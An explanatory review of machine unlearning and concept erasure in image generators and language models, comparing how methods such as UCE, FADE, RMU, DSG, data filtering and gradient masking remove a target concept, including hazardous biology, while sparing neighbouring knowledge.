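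There is less evidence on neighbours. When ScaleErasure erased Pikachu, the average CLIP score for other characters was 31.1, slightly below the 31.6 for UCE. Wang and colleagues do not give the original model's score, so the size of any loss is unknown. They also set a different token threshold for each target, so a new target might need its own tuning.

### What each method needs

The table compares the main methods by what a developer has to supply and whether the edit becomes part of the model.

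| Method | Concepts to supply besides the target | Training | Extra component or step at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | A vocabulary to search | Yes | No |
| FADE | Candidates from which it picks neighbours | Yes | No, once merged into the weights |
| UCE | A replacement and a list to keep | No | No |
| AdaVD | None | No | Yes |
| CARE | A few anchors, not too close to the target | No | Yes |
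| SPM | None | Yes | Yes |
| NLCE | A large pool from which it picks neighbours | No | Yes |
| ScaleErasure | A safe concept and some unrelated ones | No | Yes |

A step at run time is a minor inconvenience for a company that runs its own image service. CARE adds less than 1% to AdaVD's time per image, and ScaleErasure adds 9% to the original model's. The step is a serious weakness if the company publishes its model, because anyone with the files can leave it out. Bui and colleagues make the same objection to SPM's removable module. AGE, FADE and UCE are therefore the most suitable methods in the table for a public release.

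Other groups have tested UCE, SPM and AdaVD, but the results here for AGE, FADE, CARE, NLCE and ScaleErasure come from each method's developers. Tests by other groups can be much less favourable. AdaVD hardly changed Mickey Mouse or SpongeBob when it erased Snoopy, but when Shi and colleagues tested it, it kept only 61% to 71% of other breeds and flowers recognisable. They had their own method to promote, but breeds are also a harder test than a few cartoon characters.

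The papers that introduced AGE, FADE, CARE and NLCE compare them with older methods, not with one another. FADE has the strongest results on closely related concepts, while AGE's near-perfect score comes from classes as different as churches and golf balls. It would help most to test all four on the same breeds, with the same amount of the target removed, because that would show how much of the difference in their results comes from the methods and how much from the tests.

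## Which methods protect the neighbours in language models?

Most unlearning methods for language models use a retain set to protect other knowledge, so the neighbours' protection depends heavily on the text chosen for that set. RMU used general Wikipedia text, and two models it was applied to lost nearly all their virology knowledge while their overall exam scores barely changed. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and intervene only when the dangerous subject comes up, or prevent the model from learning the subject at all.

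### Retain sets drawn from near the target

Training on a retain set mainly repairs knowledge that overlaps with the text in that set, just as unlearning damages knowledge that overlaps with its target. An article about Roman roads therefore does little to restore virology. Wybitul and colleagues note that their own retain set did not protect the neighbouring subjects.

Training on text about topics close to the target protects neighbouring concepts better than training on text about more distant topics, but it can also reteach the model the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues kept harmless biology papers out of RMU's retain set for this reason.

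*What Should LLMs Forget* keeps the whole retain set but trains more often on the examples nearest the target. Its method, adaptive neighbourhood sampling, follows from its finding that answers to these examples deteriorate most. It sorts the *N* retained examples by the distance between their representations and those of the text to forget. An example with rank *r* then gets the weight

$$w = 1 + \beta \, \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r}{\lceil \alpha N \rceil}\right)$$

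where α is the share of examples that count as near and β sets how much extra weight they receive. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.2 and β = 2, the nearest example has a weight of almost 3, the 100th has a weight of 2, and everything from the 200th onwards has a weight of 1. The developer needs to calculate the distances only once, because the ranking hardly changed during training.

The experiment tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, the test in which a model has to forget famous people. It started from RULE, an earlier method based on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and added three changes one at a time. The first applies rewards to the words that carry a fact. The second flattens the model's predictions at those words, so that no answer stands out. The third is neighbourhood sampling. The table gives results for two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Scores should be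 low on questions about the targets and high on questions about their neighbours.

| Version | Targets, PPO | Neighbours, PPO | Targets, GRPO | Neighbours, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| With rewards for particular words | 27.7 | 63.9 | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| With flattened predictions as well | 24.0 | 61.6 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
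| With neighbourhood sampling as well | 23.7 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Neighbourhood sampling raised the neighbour score by about six points with either algorithm and barely affected forgetting. The gain is useful but recovers only about a quarter of what the neighbours had lost. With GRPO, it mostly made up for the harm from flattening the predictions. This damage again did not appear in scores on MMLU, a general exam, where the finished models scored 63.0% and 63.5% and the original scored 63.3%.

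Some of the remaining loss may come from the model refusing questions about the neighbours, because the method starts from a model trained to refuse questions about the targets and then rewards further refusals. The scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers.

The complete method was also tested on Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both models forgot more with it than with RULE, but their neighbour scores were up to three points lower. Neither test isolated the effect of the sampling.

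### Intervening only when the subject comes up

Sparse autoencoders, which SAeUron uses to find a concept's features in an image model, can also help with unlearning. An earlier method suppressed features linked to the target wherever they appeared, which also harmed unrelated answers. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a check on the whole prompt. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), has three steps:

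1. It compares how strongly each feature responds to the text to forget and to the retain set, and selects a small number, often 20, that respond mainly to the former.
2. For each prompt, it calculates the share of tokens that activate at least one selected feature.
3. If that share exceeds a threshold, it sets all the selected features to a large negative value throughout the prompt. Otherwise it changes nothing.

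For a prompt of *T* tokens, the share is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some selected feature is active at token } t\big]$$

The threshold is calculated from the retain set. In most of the tests, it was set so that 95% of retained passages fall below it, which means the guardrail should activate on only about 5% of them.

Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The first two columns below use only questions that the original model answered correctly with the options in every order, so the original model scores 100% by design. The last two columns come from a separate test, MUSE, in which the model had to forget the Harry Potter books but keep the contents of a Harry Potter fan wiki.

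| Method | WMDP biology (to forget) | MMLU selection (to keep) | Harry Potter books (to forget) | Fan wiki (to keep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 33.9 | 35.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| NPO | 98.0% | 99.4% | 28.2 | 37.2 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 32.6 | 37.1 |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% | 1.8 | 37.1 |

We can learn little about neighbours from the biology result, because the 305 MMLU questions covered history, computer science, geography and human ageing, but not general biology. When the target was computer security, the researchers replaced the computer science questions with biology ones, which removed the closest neighbour from the test.

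The Harry Potter result is much better evidence, since the wiki describes the same characters and events as the books. DSG removed nearly all the measured knowledge of the books without lowering the score for the wiki. However, the wiki was also the retain set used to set the threshold, so DSG had been adjusted to avoid affecting it. In the biology test, the retain set was general Wikipedia text, and nothing in the procedure specifically protected ordinary biology.

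In another version of DSG, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features by searching written descriptions of them for "Biology", without using any dangerous text. This version outperformed RMU on the same two measures. But features for biology in general presumably respond to a question about photosynthesis as well as one about anthrax, and the MMLU selection could not reveal any resulting loss of harmless biology knowledge.

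Projection, the approach behind PB&J, is a simpler way to change a model's internal representations. A developer could in principle spare the directions that retained text uses, as null-space methods do in image models. But an edit that spares every direction used by ordinary virology can remove little knowledge of dangerous virology.

### Leaving the text out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning dangerous biology. Their simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous papers, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A second version passed those documents to a classifier, which restored some of them.

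The classifier had learned from tens of thousands of general biology papers as examples of what to keep. These papers serve the same purpose as a retain set drawn from near the target, but they protect the neighbours before the language model is trained instead of repairing them afterwards. Even so, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 44% of the documents flagged by this classifier were hazardous when it was set to catch 98% of the hazardous ones. Many of the harmless documents discarded at that setting would probably concern nearby subjects.

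Filtering lowered accuracy from 43.0% to between 34.0% and 36.8%, depending on the filter, on a set of WMDP questions chosen to be hard to guess. It lowered MMLU scores from 44.9% to between 43.2% and 44.8%. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects on general abilities as minor. They also tested high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap with the target. RMU damaged virology more than any other subject, so leaving it out makes filtering and RMU hard to compare.

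A filtered model can still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer. This is a security weakness, but it also means a virologist could make up for some of the missing knowledge by providing a textbook chapter. The researchers suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a database of such material.

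### Filtering words instead of documents

A harmless article on crops may contain a single sentence about a vaccine. Document filtering has to keep or discard the whole article, while token filtering can hide just the medical words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two approaches with medicine as the target and biology as its neighbour. It tested one form of token filtering that leaves the medical words in the text but does not train the model to predict them, and another that replaces them with a blank marker.

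Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on text after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. In their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, both kinds of filtering reduced accuracy on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Accuracy fell slightly on biology and was unaffected on other subjects.

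*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides the best comparison by distance from the target, which is again medicine. It also tests a method that trains on the retained text as usual but, once every 50 steps, takes a step of gradient ascent on some of the discarded medical documents. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct answers, compared with no filtering, in models with about a billion parameters. A higher number means the model gave the correct answers a lower probability.

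| Method | Medicine (target) | Biology (neighbour) | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Even plain document filtering harmed the model's knowledge of biology about 15 times as much as its knowledge of other subjects. Leaving out medical documents therefore still causes collateral damage, because models also learn biology from them.

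Token filtering looks less selective here than in Rathi and Radford's study. With both kinds of filtering, loss rose about a third as much for biology as for medicine. But the two methods removed different amounts of medicine, and damage to biology may not grow in proportion to the amount removed.

Suppression during training was the most selective method: the rise for biology was only 14% of the rise for medicine. This is surprising because it uses gradient ascent, one of the crudest ways to make a finished model unlearn something. The ordinary training between suppression steps may repair much of the damage to neighbours. In models with 521 million parameters, suppression from the start harmed biology less than suppression that began 60% of the way through training.

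### Storing the subject in weights that can be deleted

Filters have to find the unwanted text, and stricter filters also discard more text about neighbouring subjects. Selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement, is another way to handle text that is hard to classify. Shilov and colleagues developed it to store a subject in a small set of reserved weights and then delete those weights.

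In their main experiment, a model with 254 million parameters learned from English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Each layer reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 other hidden units. Training then depended on the article's label:

- Articles marked as biology changed only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights were switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
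- The remaining articles changed all the weights in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Unmarked biology in the third group could teach the rest of the network, but once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unmarked text on that subject also tends to change those weights more than the others. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unmarked, the remaining network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

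The experiment on the Wikipedia model compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. After masking, the model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. Masking therefore damaged the neighbours more than leaving out only the biology articles did, but it removed more biology knowledge for a given amount of damage to them.

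With the weak filter, the model also did worse on the neighbouring subjects than with no filter, even though the training data still included every article on those subjects. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a model trained without text about cells has less background for learning about disease.

### Costs and labels

Neighbourhood sampling and DSG are the only methods in the table that a developer can apply to a finished model.

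| Method | What the developer has to provide | Extra computation | Largest model tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood sampling | Text to forget and text to keep | One pass over the retain set, besides the unlearning | 8 billion |
| DSG | Text to forget and text to keep | A sparse autoencoder and a check on each prompt | 2 billion |
| Document filtering | Examples of hazardous and harmless documents | Less than 1% of training | 6.9 billion |
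| Token filtering | A sample of text with medical words marked | A small fraction of training | 1.8 billion |
| Suppression during training | A ranking of documents by medical content | About 2% more training steps | 1 billion |
| Gradient masking | Topic labels, which may be incomplete | 5% to 6% of training | 254 million |

The training methods are cheap only for a developer who is already planning to train a model. Labels can cost more than computation. O'Brien and colleagues relied on the WMDP collection, and they report that creating it and its test questions cost more than $200,000. Token labels can be produced automatically. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to mark medical words in a sample, then trained a small classifier on the result. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well.

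Like run-time methods for image models, DSG offers little protection once the model's files are public. Gradient masking has an unusual advantage for neighbouring fields because one training run produces both a full model, which a company could offer to vetted medical researchers, and a restricted one for everyone else.

None of these studies used RippleBench, so they have no ripple curves to compare with those of RMU and ELM. Glarou and Jaggi, Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues each measured three levels of distance: the target, its closest neighbours and everything else. *What Should LLMs Forget* plotted damage against distance to motivate its method, but reported the method's benefit as a single score for all neighbours. DSG's biology test used only a general benchmark.

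### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

The largest of these models is far smaller than the leading companies' models, and most of the evidence on how the methods scale is about how well they remove the target concept, not how well they protect its neighbours. Rathi and Radford found that filtering suppressed medical abilities more effectively as models grew. In the bilingual experiment, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

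Glarou and Jaggi's results include the damage to a neighbouring subject, biology, at four model sizes from 113 million to about a billion parameters. With document filtering, biology loss rose by 0.49, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.44, with no improvement as models grew. With suppression during training, the rise shrank with size, from 1.01 to 0.73, 0.70 and 0.59. The last figure is partly due to a gentler setting, but the setting did not change during the fall from 1.01 to 0.70.

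Much larger models could reverse the trend in removal. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Developers would then need stricter filters, which would discard more text about neighbouring subjects.

Several leading companies already filter their training data for harmful content. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. Without those details, outside researchers cannot tell how much ordinary biology the filters also remove.

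## Can a concept be removed thoroughly without harm to its neighbours?

Even the most careful methods either leave some of the concept in place or harm its neighbours. CARE fully spares the Clumber spaniel only at a setting that leaves most of the springer in place, and a filter that catches nearly all dangerous biology also discards many harmless papers. Better methods might avoid this trade-off, or it may be unavoidable because of the way concepts share their parts.

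### The argument from shared parts

The case that some damage is unavoidable rests on three premises:

1. A concept consists of parts.
2. Its neighbours use the same parts.
3. A model that keeps the parts can put the concept together again.

If all three hold, the concept can still be recovered while its parts remain in the model, and removing those parts harms everything else that uses them.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. They argue that a model that has unlearned one way of making a dangerous chemical may work it out again from the harmless chemistry it retains, or find another way. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out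 that formulas for toxic molecules can follow from what a high-school chemistry course teaches, but removing everything the course teaches would go much too far.

### How well do the premises hold?

The idea that a concept consists of parts fits some targets better than others. For Spider-Man, Bogen and colleagues list comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. A model that lacked all of these could not draw Spider-Man, but it could not draw much else either. In contrast, a model that can write digits can produce any private phone number, including one that its developer deleted from the training data. It can't connect that number to its owner without some learned link between them, and hardly anything else depends on that link.

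There is good evidence that neighbouring concepts share parts. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion got visibly worse at drawing a "person" as more celebrities were erased. Although every celebrity has a distinctive face, erasing enough of them also suppressed features common to people in general. But the amount of sharing can change. In the small Wikipedia models, keeping biology separate during training reduced the damage to other knowledge.

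The claim that a model can rebuild a removed capability from related knowledge has the least evidence. Barez and colleagues argue for it but do not measure it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are some evidence against it, since they learned ordinary biology and still did worse on questions about dangerous biology. But those models were small, and rebuilding a capability takes reasoning. A much more capable model might be able to do it, so the argument probably gets stronger as models improve.

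A concept that seems to have come back may have been present all along. Bogen and colleagues show that CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, but it did include people's own photographs of the character, from places such as Disney World, so the model did not have to invent him from other cartoons.

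### Removing only what is distinctive

Even if concepts share parts, removing one may not require removing the shared parts. It may be enough to remove whatever is distinctive about the target or, for a celebrity, to cut the link between the name and the face. A request for Bill Clinton would then produce a generic man in a suit, and requests for Bill Murray would be unaffected.

Tu and colleagues apply this idea to the damage they found. They change each weight matrix *W* by adding a product *AB*, and they fix *B* in advance so that it gives zero for vectors that represent "person". For such a vector *h*,

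$$(W + AB)h = Wh + A(Bh) = Wh$$

Training then adjusts only *A*. This can change whatever distinguishes one celebrity from people in general, but in principle it cannot affect the model's concept of a person.

Some methods score well on both removal and preservation, notably FADE for images and gradient masking for language models. Shilov and colleagues found that masking raised the loss across biology text in general, not just on a few words that the model now got badly wrong. The lost knowledge was also much harder to restore than after RMU.

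These scores leave much untested. Human judges rated FADE's removal far lower than the classifiers did. A test that uses the target's name can miss that a description still produces it, as happened with Receler and artists' styles. Models that failed WMDP's questions did much better on RippleBench's questions about the same topics, so a low score on one set of questions doesn't prove thorough removal. The masking experiment measured only loss, in a model that Shilov and colleagues considered too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

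### Steering away or destroying

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues tested whether more thorough removal does more harm. They erased ten objects and three artists' styles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They looked for the target by requesting it by name and by running several tests for leftover knowledge. The table gives the result of the strongest of these tests and the accuracy on concepts they did not erase. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to get better at the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

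| Method | Target recognised when named | Target recognised in the strongest test | Other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |

All seven methods appear to remove the target concept when the prompt names it. Their results differ on the strongest test, where the methods that left the least of the target also did the most harm to other concepts. Shallow removal can often be undone, so how thoroughly a method removes the concept matters most to a developer who publishes a model's weights.

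The images that the edited models drew in place of the target also suggest two mechanisms. Models edited with gradient ascent or Task Vector often drew one particular substitute. Lu and colleagues expect this from destruction, because the prompt still guides the model towards the target, but the model can no longer produce it and draws something similar. Models edited with ESD drew more varied images that resembled those drawn without a prompt, as if the prompt no longer guided the model to a concept it still had. The methods don't divide neatly between the two mechanisms, since STEREO and Task Vector appeared thorough in some tests but not in others.

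This experiment is weak evidence about neighbours, because the other concepts were just the remaining items on the list. The test for an erased springer, for example, included a church and a garbage truck. Lu and colleagues conclude that destroying a concept tends to affect related concepts more, which is plausible, but they did not choose any concepts for their resemblance to the target. Testing seven existing methods also cannot show that the trade-off is necessary. Some of the harm from gradient ascent, for instance, may occur because the technique is crude.

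### Erasing a wider area on purpose

RealEra, the method of Liu and colleagues, tries to keep the target concept removed by erasing nearby concepts too. It adds random noise to the vector for the target's prompt and keeps the results that stay within a set distance and a set range of cosine similarity. It then trains the model to treat these nearby points like the replacement concept. Because the points come from random noise, nobody has to list synonyms.

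When the target was "automobile", this step reduced the share of synonym prompts that still produced an automobile from 22.2% to 3.2%, but recognition of nine other classes, including trucks and birds, fell from 98.9% to 88.2%. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled a second set of points further from the target and trained the model to keep its original response to them. Recognition of the other classes recovered to 97.5%, while the share of synonym prompts that produced an automobile rose only to 4.8%.

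The average could hide a large loss in one class, even though this looks like thorough removal with little harm. An average fall of 10.7 points across nine classes totals about 96 points, so the model could have lost trucks almost completely and nothing else. Even in the final version, the score for trucks alone could have fallen by about 13 points.

Random noise also can't separate synonyms from neighbours. Liu and colleagues list both the Antonov An-225, a cargo plane, and "airport" among the concepts that might bring back an erased "airplane". The An-225 should be erased too because it is an airplane, but many people would still want pictures of airports. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined which associated concepts an erasure should cover.

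### Which kinds of thing should go?

Saha and colleagues found that erasing a broad category often removes very little. They erased "vehicle", then asked for particular vehicles, such as a car or a red car, and used CLIP to check whether the pictures still showed a vehicle. Depending on the method, 92% to 95% did, compared with 96% before the edit. With each of the six methods, a model edited to erase "food" still produced a large pizza when asked for one.

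The figure stayed above 80% with every method in seven of the 11 categories. (The paper's text gives six in one place and eight in another, but its detailed results show seven.) Kitchen items and indoor objects were the main exceptions, scoring 57% to 66% after erasure.

Erasing the members of a group one by one removed the target more thoroughly than erasing them together. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "teddy bear" together, such as "red teddy bear" and "large teddy bear", the models still drew teddy bears. When they erased the variants one by one, none of the models did. They report this comparison only for the target, so erasing the variants one by one may also have done more harm to its neighbours.

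Saha and colleagues count a surviving car as a leak because their target includes everything below "vehicle" on the tree. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang and colleagues instead include puppies and Labradors among the neighbours that a model should keep after losing "dog". A model that still drew Labradors would therefore pass Wang and colleagues' test but fail the one used by Saha and colleagues.

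The same question arises with characters and artists. *DyME* (2025) distinguishes a brand (Disney), a series (*Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*) and a character (Mickey Mouse), and reports that more individual concepts leak through as the target widens from character to brand. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, while erasing Munch's leaves Van Gogh's intact. They say current methods cannot give that much control.

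### A different ripple curve for each purpose

How far an erasure should reach depends on why the developer wants it. For a private person, it should be narrow. The model should lose everything that links the name to a face, an address or a medical history, but nothing about relatives, colleagues or people who share the name. Thorough removal without collateral damage seems most achievable here, because the target is mostly a set of links that little else depends on. Barez and colleagues call privacy the most viable use of unlearning for a similar reason, since it concerns specific, identifiable data.

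Even here, someone has to decide where the concept ends. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should cover family photographs, or those in which the person only appears in the background. A model might also infer a person's illness from what it knows about similar people and a few details in the prompt. Removing the knowledge behind that inference would damage far too much else, so blocking the answer makes more sense. Steering the model away from information can be enough for some privacy purposes. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain personal information out of its search results in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the stored data.

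For a protected character, the damage curve should have a narrow, high plateau with a steep edge. The plateau covers Mickey Mouse in any pose and under any description, because a user who avoids his name can still get a picture that infringes copyright. It may also cover Minnie, if the same owner objects. Damage should drop to zero before it reaches other cartoon mice, since US copyright protects a particular expression, not the idea of a mouse with a face.

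Distance alone can't determine what should happen on the plateau. US law may permit a parody that closely resembles Mickey Mouse, while an equally close copy on a T-shirt may infringe. An edited model has no information about what a user will do with the picture. Bogen and colleagues note that even courts struggle to distinguish permitted uses from infringing ones.

For a weapons capability, the loss of knowledge should be high over a broad area and then taper off gradually. Missing one route to a pathogen could be disastrous, so a developer may reasonably give up some specialised virology. The loss should be small for clinical medicine and close to zero for school biology. The argument from shared parts is also strongest here, because so many of the parts have legitimate uses. A user who already has most of a recipe may need only one harmless-looking detail, and no removal that spares ordinary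 chemistry can guarantee that the model won't supply it.

Losing the target concept itself can also do harm. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may be worse at recognising and avoiding them.
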